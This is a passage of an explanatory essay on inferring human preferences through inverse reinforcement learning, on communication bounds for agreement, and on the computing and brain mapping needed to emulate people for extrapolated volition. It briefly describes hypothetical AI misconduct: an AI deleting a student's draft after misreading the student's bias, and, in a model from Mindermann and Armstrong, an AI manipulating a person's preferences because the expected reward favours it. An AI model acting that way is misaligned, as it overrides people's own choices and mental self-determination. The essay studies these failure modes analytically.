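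The argument for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to contain many detailed judgements about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person would have to include the size of each such effect, and therefore how far each choice departs from what the person wants. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When researchers argued for one answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. If judgements of rationality depend on who makes them and when, Fred's policy doesn't contain them, and a program that includes them has to be longer.

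Other definitions of simplicity run into similar problems. A programming language could use the single symbol 0 for the right explanation of Fred, but we would already need to know that explanation to choose the language. Counting running time as well as length does not help either, as Mindermann and Armstrong show in an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The explanation that rewards Fred for what he does looks slow, because the planner has to check every action against his policy, but a slightly longer planner can recognise a reward function of this form and run the policy directly.

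### Slightly wrong models of people

Most IRL methods avoid the ambiguity by assuming a particular kind of planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong, for three standard models. In the optimality model, the person always takes the best action under their own reward function. In the Boltzmann model, the person is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The maximal causal entropy model is similar, except that the person also gets a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

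For a single choice between cake and salad, the Boltzmann model gives

*P*(cake) = *e*<sup>*βQ*(cake)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*βQ*(cake)</sup> + *e*<sup>*βQ*(salad)</sup>).

Here *Q* is the value of taking an option and acting well afterwards, and *β* measures how consistently the person chooses the better option. If cake is worth one point more than salad and *β* is 1, Fred takes the cake about 73% of the time. Someone who wrongly believes that *β* is 2 would conclude that cake is worth only half a point more. This error is harmless because it halves every difference in value, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

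Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann model tolerates if we need to rank all policies correctly. If we need only the best policy, we can still find it as long as the person never rules out an action completely and their most likely action in every situation is the best one. Someone who regularly underestimates how long a job will take may not meet the second condition. The maximal causal entropy model still ranks policies correctly if we get the size of the bonus wrong, but it tolerates no other error, and the optimality model tolerates none.

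Errors about how much a person discounts the future are more serious. Suppose Fred values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, and a reward function gives him 900 extra points for entering a certain shop but takes away 1,000 the next day. To him, the loss is equivalent to losing 900 points today, so the gain and loss cancel out and don't affect his behaviour. If we believe he values tomorrow at 91% of today, the same reward function appears to give him a reason to avoid the shop, while at 89% it appears to give him a reason to go in.

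A model of the environment can fail in the same way. Suppose walking is worth 0 points to Fred, and he instead takes a bus that is on time exactly half the time. Perhaps every bus ride is worth 1 point to him, or perhaps a late bus is worth 1,001 points and a punctual one −999, which also averages 1. His choice fits both reward functions equally well. But if the bus starts being on time 51% of the time, Fred should still take it under the first reward function, while under the second a ride is worth −19 points on average and he should walk.

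Skalse and Abate prove general versions of both results. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, which reflects how much someone could lose by following one when the other is correct. If the assumed discount rate or the model of the environment is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one can reach at least 0.5, which makes them almost unrelated. Even if the original model was exactly right, an inferred reward function can be wrong by the maximum distance of 1 when we use it in a slightly different environment.

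These are worst cases, and they depend on implausible reward functions, such as one in which Fred prefers late buses. If we exclude such functions, the errors may be much smaller, but that requires another assumption about what people want. In the experiments in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrong models of behaviour could cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors fell as the models improved. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer, but they do not show that nearly correct models usually fail.

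The results about new environments matter for idealised preferences because the idealised person is in a different situation, with more knowledge, more time and perhaps more concern for the distant future. We observe Fred in the world as he now understands it, then use what we inferred to predict what he would want after fifty years of study. An error in the model of his present preferences may have little effect until the extrapolation step.

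Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Their proof uses people who are almost indifferent between all their options, and such people may be rare. If Fred takes cake 60% of the time, a hundred observed choices are enough to tell this reliably from 50%, but if he takes it 50.1% of the time, it takes about a million. The number of choices needed grows with the inverse square of the gap from 50%, so a preference one-tenth as strong takes a hundred times as much data. Limited data adds uncertainty to the ambiguities that remain even with infinite data. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data in their theorems, and credit Metelli and colleagues with an analysis of how much IRL needs when data is limited.

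An observer can sometimes learn more about preferences from irrational people than from rational ones. In an example from *Human irrationality*, an agent stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't learn from its choice which reward that is. An optimistic agent risks going towards the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from that choice, but one who assumes the agent is rational may draw the wrong conclusion.

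### Normative assumptions, and learning biases from data

People often judge, and often agree, that someone has acted against their own interests. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An AI that had them could rule out the minimiser and the fixed habit, and might learn the rest from data. Mindermann and Armstrong want to find the smallest set that is enough.

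Finding one is difficult because even ordinary behaviour can be interpreted in several ways. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Most people would think the student underestimated the work. An AI that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might instead infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

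Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying each bias in advance. They could not do this without assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal. The first assumption is strong, since people may have different habits and shortcuts for different kinds of task.

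The researchers tested the idea on simulated people in small grid worlds, each with 196 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some simulated people planned perfectly. Others looked only a short way ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid them, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random errors. A neural network learned to imitate how they planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how well a perfect planner would do by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible score.

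On average, a network that assumed perfect planning scored 67%, and one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour scored 80%. When the network learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, the average rose to almost 90%. Without known rewards, but starting from a model of optimal planning, it scored about 86%. Some of the error came from the network itself. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the networks that had learned the planner. The same algorithm scored under 9% for some of the simulated people who made random errors, because it assumed that people never make such errors.

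Shah and colleagues also tried removing the assumption that people are close to optimal. The average score fell to about 3%, yet this version predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planners' actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. The network had learned an accurate description of what the simulated people did, but with rewards that were almost useless for helping them. The theorem allows this outcome, and it occurred here in an ordinary training run.

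We know the true rewards in these experiments because the researchers chose them. With real people, we have no known rewards to check the inferred ones against, so we would have to judge the assumptions in other ways.

### Looking inside the brain

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. A brain scan could provide more information, because two people with the same policy may arrive at it through different mental processes. Another appendix to their paper gives the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand is strong, but he is playing so confidently that he might have the one hand that beats it. She calls his bet instead of folding.

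Perhaps Alice wants to win money, and has estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below half.

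The code settles the question only if we know what its parts mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might not represent the chance of winning. A brain has no variable names, only patterns of activity, and someone has to decide which patterns are beliefs and which are desires. We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but when we interpret that behaviour we again assume she is fairly sensible about getting what she wants.

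Brain data could resolve some of the ambiguity. If we saw Fred's brain compare the expected pleasure of cake and salad and then choose the option with the higher value, we would have good evidence against the idea that he was just following a fixed habit. We could require the planner and reward function to correspond to real processes in his brain, as Ku's program does. The three useless explanations would then be much harder to defend, and the theorem doesn't rule out this approach.

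But we would still need a rule that connects brain processes to what a person wants. Suppose a scan shows that Fred's plan to kill Steve comes from hatred. The scan could show how strong the hatred is and how it influences his choice, but not whether it is one of his preferences or something that distorts them. Ku proposes using Fred's own standards for how he should decide, which is also a normative assumption. It may be a better one than we could make from behaviour alone, because a scan might show whether he holds those standards and how they affect him.

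### Acting on uncertain preferences

An AI that is unsure what people want may benefit from changing their preferences. In a model in Mindermann and Armstrong's appendices, an AI is 99% confident that it should serve Fred's present preferences. The other 1% is on the view that, if it manipulates him, it should serve whatever he wants afterwards. If it leaves him alone, he gets 10 points either way. If it makes him crave something very easy to provide, he gets 9.5 points by his present preferences, or 100 if the new ones count. The expected value of manipulating him is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so the AI manipulates Fred even though it is 99% confident that doing so leaves him worse off.

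The AI also has a reason to interfere when it knows Fred's preferences perfectly. If he is irrational, it can improve his score by making him pursue his goals more effectively, whether or not he agrees. Mindermann and Armstrong note that their model cannot yet represent mental integrity or self-determination. One could add a reward for Fred keeping control of his own mind, but behaviour alone cannot show how large that reward should be. Kosoy's protocol removes the first incentive, but that doesn't help if the AI has inferred people's preferences wrongly.

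### Finding the simplest program

Even with the right assumptions, we would need enough computing power to use them. Christiano's definition, for example, relies on a simplest program that no algorithm can find in every case.

To see why, suppose we had an algorithm that could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. The program might be only 10,000 bits long, but it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can produce. This is a contradiction, so the algorithm cannot exist. An algorithm that always found the shortest program for a string would also give us that program's length, so it cannot exist either.

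Despite this result, we can still find good short programs, as file compression does. If someone finds a 5,000-bit program that reproduces some data, we know that the data's complexity is at most 5,000 bits, but we generally can't prove that no shorter program would work.

We can also limit how long each program may run. This makes the search finite, but it may still take extremely long. There are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> programs of exactly 100 bits, and a machine that tested 10<sup>15</sup> of them per second would need about 40 million years. A hundred bits is roughly a dozen characters of text, and a useful model of a person would be far longer. In practice, researchers train neural networks by adjusting them step by step, without searching through all the alternatives. The resulting models predict well but are not guaranteed to be the simplest. The lack of a guarantee is not the main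 obstacle, because even the simplest explanation may get a person's preferences wrong.

Exact methods also become impractical when there are many possible situations. A computer can easily store a value for each of the 196 squares in one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds. If a situation depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> situations, and no computer can list them all. Approximate methods are then the only choice. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the approximation lowered the score by about 11 points even in a tiny world.

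### How many messages it takes to agree

An AI could also ask people what they want, instead of only watching them. In one version, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot play a game in which they share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. The game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, which makes it easier to solve, but it is still hard to apply when there are many possible situations. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) examines how much communication such cooperation needs.

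In his model, a person called Alice and a robot called Rob want to estimate how good some outcome would be. There are *D* possible states of the world. Alice and Rob start with different beliefs and different information about which state is the true one. They take turns sending messages, which could simply be their current estimates. Each message rules out some of the states that the listener thought possible. They finish when their estimates are very likely to be close together. If *ε* is the largest difference they will accept and *δ* is the largest acceptable chance of a bigger one, Nayebi proves that they need at most on the order of

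*D* + 1 / (*ε*<sup>2</sup>*δ*<sup>2</sup>)

messages. Suppose that *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05. The second term is then 160,000. With 20 yes-or-no facts, *D* is about a million, and the conversation might be possible for two computers. With 100 facts, *D* is about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

The number of messages depends heavily on the assumption that Alice and Rob start with different beliefs. Aaronson showed earlier that two agents who would have the same beliefs given the same information need only about 1 / (*δε*<sup>2</sup>) messages, however many states there are. In this example that is 8,000, ignoring constant factors. Nayebi thinks it unrealistic to assume that an AI and a person share starting beliefs on every task, since even two people usually don't.

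An upper bound like this shows that a certain number of messages is enough, but not that so many are necessary. Nayebi also proves a lower bound: when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially, no method can avoid needing a large number of messages. These results assume that agents have unlimited computing power and communicate perfectly. With limited computing power and unclear messages, agents can still agree, but the resources they need can grow exponentially with the number of states, tasks and agents.

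The bounds cover every possible problem of a given size, including ones in which each of the *D* states matters separately. Ordinary preferences are probably simpler. Whether Fred wants a box depends on whether it contains the diamond, and hardly at all on most other facts. If only 20 of the 100 facts affect what he wants, and Alice and Rob know which 20, they can work with about a million states. Nayebi also looks for conditions that keep the number of relevant states small. Nobody knows how many facts would matter to a person who had thought for fifty years and might have discovered that many facts they used to ignore are important.

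For *N* agents and *M* tasks, Nayebi's upper bound becomes *MN*<sup>2</sup>*D* + *M*<sup>3</sup>*N*<sup>7</sup> / (*ε*<sup>2</sup>*δ*<sup>2</sup>), again ignoring constant factors. With eight billion people, *N*<sup>7</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>69</sup>. But the method behind this bound makes every pair of agents agree on every task, which is much more than CEV needs. CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and an AI could estimate where they do from a sample of people who never exchange a message.

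## Estimates of the computing needed to run human brains

The computing needed for simulated reflection depends mainly on *F*, the FLOP/s required to run a model of one person in real time. Estimates of *F* for a human brain range from about 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup>. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail a model needs to think like the person it copies. Simulating 500 years of reflection for one person would occupy a large AI cluster for about two days at the low estimate and trillions of years at the high one.

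### Counting operations

The usual way to estimate *F* is to decide which parts of the brain the model will track, then multiply their number by the operations each update takes and by the number of updates per second. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, did this for a series of models with more and more detail. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, lists their estimates for the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible:

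| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and how strongly it affects others | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents and voltages within each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10<sup>25</sup> |

Sandberg and Bostrom also projected when $1 million would buy this much computing. According to AI Impacts, they expected it to buy enough for the spiking level in 2019 if prices followed the supercomputer trend, or in 2042 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers. For the metabolome level, the dates were 2044 and 2087. The supercomputer El Capitan passed 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2024, but machines of that class typically cost about $600 million.

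The operation counts in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) show where such numbers come from. The simplest common model of a neuron is leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which slowly leaks away, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage passes a threshold. Each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. For the brain's 86 billion neurons, that is about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s.

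A Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let charged particles through the neuron's membrane. At 1,000 operations per neuron per millisecond, the total rises to about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into five compartments, so that different branches can have different voltages, raises it to about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Some researchers think a faithful model may need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would multiply the total by roughly another 100.

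Synapses, the connections between neurons, often take more computing to simulate than the neurons themselves. The human cortex has on the order of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. If a program updates each one every tenth of a millisecond, it makes 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second. It could instead update a synapse only when a signal arrives. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) gives a firing rate for cortical neurons of up to about ten times per second, so this would take at most about 10<sup>15</sup> updates per second. The way a model is programmed can therefore change the computing it needs by a factor of 1,000. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from this approach, but warn that the savings may shrink when many densely connected neurons fire at once. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are harder to simulate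 this way because their state changes continuously.

The highest estimates come from modelling chemistry in more detail. The most detailed models simulate individual atoms, but these simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this approach unrealistic for even one neuron over any useful period. Such detail may also be unnecessary. For example, if a hormone makes a group of neurons fire more easily, one number might represent its effect without simulating its molecules. But researchers can find out which details they can leave out only by building models and comparing them with real brains.

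Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) estimated the computing needed to run two models of a whole human brain. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the more complex one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses whose strength varies over short periods. They concluded that either would need a very large cluster to run in real time, but probably not one larger than the largest AI companies can build. They do not claim that either model would be faithful to a person. Both leave out the long-lasting changes in synapses that are thought to underlie learning, so a person simulated this way could not form new memories or learn from years of studying ethics.

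### Matching a brain's abilities

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how much computing is enough to do what the brain can do, which may be much less than it takes to copy a particular brain. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods.

Like Sandberg and Bostrom's method, his mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses, but only in enough detail to perform tasks as well as a brain does. If a simple model of a neuron leads to equally good decisions, the estimate can leave out the rest of the neuron's biology.

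The functional method compares part of the brain with a computer that does a similar job. Suppose a program using 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s recognises objects as well as a region containing 1% of the brain's capacity. Multiplying by 100 gives 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. The researcher Eric Drexler made several such comparisons between AI systems and neural tasks and, according to AI Impacts, concluded that machines running at around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. The scaling is the method's weak point, because the regions we can compare with programs may not be typical of the regions we use to think about what we want.

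The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at body temperature. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of useful operations per second. An emulation could still need more FLOP/s than this, because it has to calculate currents and chemical reactions that happen physically in a real brain. This is one reason an estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for a chemical model is compatible with a much lower estimate of the brain's own capacity.

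The communication method estimates the brain's computing from how much information its parts send one another. A computer's ability to move data is related to how much arithmetic it can usefully do, so the brain's communication gives some evidence about its computing. The conversion is uncertain because the ratio of communication to computing may be different in a brain than in a computer.

In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. That estimate covers any program that can do the tasks, even one that works nothing like a brain, so 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s may not be enough to reproduce Fred. Two people can be equally good at chess, arithmetic and conversation but want very different things.

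Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The unrecorded parts of the person matter for an extrapolation because reflection may depend on them. A program using the amount of computing Carlsmith estimates might still be good enough if it had learned the right things about Fred, but then the difficulty would be getting the data rather than the computing.

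### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These simulations provide a check on the theoretical counts because their running time includes the time spent moving data between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two human-scale simulations: a model of the cerebellum run on Japan's K computer, and the Digital Twin Brain, run on a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI.

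The largest detailed model of a mouse's brain simulates the whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) developed the simulation with the Allen Institute and other partners. It divides each neuron into many compartments. *CerebroSim* (2026) gives its size and the number of processors, and the news item *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* gives its speed. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, representing each area by a square millimetre of cortex.

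| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Times slower than real time | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 | Neural activity during a reflexive eye movement |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Brain scan signals and, after training, ratings of images |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 | Resting activity |
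| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 | Resting activity |

The Digital Twin Brain came closest to modelling something like a preference. Its developers adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at images, then trained it to predict how those people rated the images emotionally. Its predictions correlated at 0.655 with the real ratings, which accounts for about 43% of the variation. This is some evidence that a large brain model can carry information about people's responses, but the model was trained for this task, and a much smaller statistical model might do as well.

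The model also has far less structure than a human brain. Its developers set the connections between regions using scans with a resolution of 3 millimetres, and gave each cortical neuron about 1,000 incoming synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number for individual mammalian neurons between 8,000 and 30,000. According to Golosio and colleagues, the software doesn't store information about individual synapses, so it could not hold the connections that make one person's brain different from another's. Even this simplified model runs 65 times slower than real time, so 500 years of reflection would take 32,500 years.

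The running times suggest that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is optimistic for a model built from neurons. The K computer could do 11.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so at 578 seconds per simulated second it used about 6.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP of capacity for each second of cerebellar activity. Based on the operation counts above, the neurons' own equations should need less than 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP of this. Synapses, communication and processors waiting for data took up the rest. Better software could recover some of this capacity, but the measured figure is already above Sandberg and Bostrom's 10<sup>18</sup> for a spiking model of the whole brain.

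A similar calculation for the mouse cortex gives a higher figure. *CerebroSim* reports the developers' estimate that Fugaku ran their model at 7.31 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. If it kept up that rate for the 32 seconds needed to simulate one second of mouse activity, it used about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, or 26 billion per neuron. With the same amount of computing per neuron, a human brain would need about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum and many of them are small, so the true figure might be several times lower, which would put it somewhat below the 10<sup>22</sup> that Sandberg and Bostrom gave for electrophysiology.

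Work on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, has not yet produced a result to add to the table. Golosio and colleagues projected that it could hold a network of 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex, with 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Futurism wrongly reported that they had shown such a network running on the machine. Their largest run had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of another supercomputer, Leonardo. For bigger networks, they had a few processors build their own share of the connections as if the rest existed, and measured the memory and time this took. The connections were random, so a full run would test the computer without modelling anyone's cortex.

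*CerebroSim* has since presented a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on another supercomputer, LineShine. That is about twice as many synapses as in the Digital Twin Brain, and suggests that machines can now handle networks with roughly as many connections as a human cortex. Markus Diesmann, who leads the JUPITER project, expects large networks to do things that small ones cannot. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told *New Scientist*, in remarks that appear in Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman*, that simulations as big as a brain are possible but simulations of a brain are not. Anton Arkhipov, one of the developers of the mouse model, likewise told GeekWire that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. He thought simulations the size of a monkey brain were within reach, but said that making them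 realistic would take much more data and work on the models.

### The cost of 500 years of reflection

Suppose that a model of Fred needs only 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and that we want to know what he would think after 500 years. That is ten times as long as in Yudkowsky's example. Since 500 years is about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, the run takes

1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> = 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

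The AI company xAI built a cluster called Colossus from 100,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues put its theoretical speed at over 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s for low-precision arithmetic, and noted that xAI planned to double its size. At full speed, the original cluster would finish Fred's 500 years in about 44 hours.

For eight billion people, the total is about 1.3 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, which would take the same cluster 40 million years. Running everyone at once in real time would require 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, or about 80,000 such clusters, and would take 500 years. Finishing in one year would require 40 million clusters.

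The other estimates of *F* give:

| FLOP/s per person | FLOP for one person | Time on one cluster | FLOP for everyone | Clusters to run everyone in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 44 hours | 1.3 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 80,000 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 5 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 80 million |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 50,000 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>42</sup> | 800 billion |
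| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> | 50 million years | 1.3 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 800 trillion |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 5 trillion years | 1.3 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

If a faithful model has to include chemical concentrations, simulating Fred alone takes slightly more computing than simulating everyone would at the lowest estimate. Uncertainty about the level of detail therefore affects the total more than the number of people does.

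Computers will improve, but unevenly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. An 80,000-fold improvement at these rates would take about 20 years for processing, 48 for memory and 67 for connections. The trends may not last that long.

Memory also limits how many people a computer can simulate at once. If a model stores one four-byte number for each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, it needs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. El Capitan has enough processing speed for about 1,700 people at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, but its 5.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes of fast memory could hold only 13 such models. Simulating people one after another reduces the memory needed without changing the total number of operations, but people simulated at different times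 cannot talk to each other.

The easiest way to reduce the total is to simulate fewer people. A random sample of about 2,700 people is enough, by the usual opinion-poll formula, for the precision in Yudkowsky's example, which is 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree. If each person needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, simulating them all for 500 years would take about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or 13 years on the cluster. At 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s each, it would take 13,000 years. An AI might also avoid most of the computing by reasoning about the results without running the models, as Christiano hoped.

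### Costs outside the estimate

These totals cover one run of each brain but leave out the body it would also need. Learned movements depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones continually affect mood and desire. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how closely an emulation must copy the original body. One view is that much of a person's temperament depends on their body's particular chemistry. The other is that a generic body would be enough, since people can lose limbs, organs or senses and remain who they are. A simple body in a virtual world probably adds little to the computing needed to simulate billions of neurons, but a detailed model of the body's organs and chemistry could add a lot.

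The environment also has to supply whatever the person is supposed to learn. If Fred studies medicine for fifty years, his simulated books and experiments must give correct information. Storing existing knowledge takes few computing resources, but if he wants to run an experiment that nobody has done, someone would have to do it in the real world or simulate it accurately.

Yudkowsky wanted people to have "grown up farther together", so Fred needs others to argue with, and simulating them takes more computing. If we want only Fred's preferences but give him 150 companions modelled in as much detail as he is, the computing needed rises 151-fold. If we are simulating everyone anyway, the companions require no extra brain models, but the models must stay synchronised and the machine has to carry their conversations. Less detailed companions would need less computing, but they might say things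 that the real people would never say, which could change Fred's values.

Measuring the spread of outcomes takes repeated runs. Suppose Fred ends up supporting a proposal in half of his possible futures. With 100 runs, the estimated share will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 runs by about half a point. The runs must also vary in relevant ways, such as whom Fred meets or which book he reads first. If every run contains the same error in the model of his brain, the results may all be wrong even if they agree closely.

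The estimates also assume that an accurate model of Fred already exists. Fitting a model to a brain takes more computing, perhaps a great deal, and Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure because the amount depends on the model and the data. Nobody yet has the data to fit a model of a human brain at the level of single neurons.

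## Brain mapping and the emulation of animal nervous systems

An emulation of a particular person would have to start from data about that person's brain. The most detailed data available would be a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for a worm and for adult fruit flies, but only for tiny pieces of mouse and human cortex. Models built from the fly's wiring predict some of its behaviour well, though the wiring leaves much undetermined. At recent prices per neuron, mapping one human brain would cost trillions of dollars.

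### How researchers make a connectome

The two sides of a synapse are only 20 to 30 nanometres apart, and the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so most connectomes come from electron microscopes. In the process Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers kill the animal while filling its brain with chemicals that hold the tissue in place. They remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. After a microscope images every section, software lines up the images, follows each neuron from one section to the next and marks the synapses.

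People then correct the software's mistakes by hand, which is called proofreading. The software may split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. An axon one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even a very low error rate per image leaves many neurons broken or wrongly joined.

Expansion microscopy images tissue without an electron microscope. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it. In a 2025 test on mouse cortex, the tissue grew about 16-fold in each direction, so a standard light microscope could resolve details originally about 20 nanometres across. Fluorescent labels also showed which proteins were at the synapses, something electron microscopy mostly cannot do. The microscope covered about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, it would take roughly 900,000 years to image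 a human brain, although faster optics could shorten this a great deal.

Another method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, like a barcode, so that software can match two pieces of a neuron across a gap. The research organisation E11 Bio tested this on mouse hippocampus with 18 proteins, which made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But living neurons have to make the proteins, so engineered viruses would have to be delivered throughout a person's brain before death.

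Mapping a whole brain in any of these ways destroys it, so nobody could map Fred's brain and then ask him whether the model represented his wishes correctly. The map would also show his brain as it was when he died, perhaps after years of illness. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend extrapolating the volition of all living humans, but a procedure that relied on connectomes could include only dead people whose brains had been preserved in time.

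### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of human cortex

John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images, which took 15 years, and they combined sections from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the worm and for the main maps since:

| Sample | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
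|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm, 1986 | 300 | About 5,000 | Traced entirely by hand |
| Whole brain of an adult fly (FlyWire, 2024) | 140,000 | Over 50 million | Complete |
| 1 mm<sup>3</sup> of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS, 2025) | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| 1 mm<sup>3</sup> of human temporal cortex (Shapson-Coe and colleagues, 2024) | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells in the first release |

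The FlyWire team needed about 33 person-years of proofreading. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is just under half an hour per neuron, compared with about 11 hours in an early trial on images of the same brain. Another group has since mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which together contain about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many.

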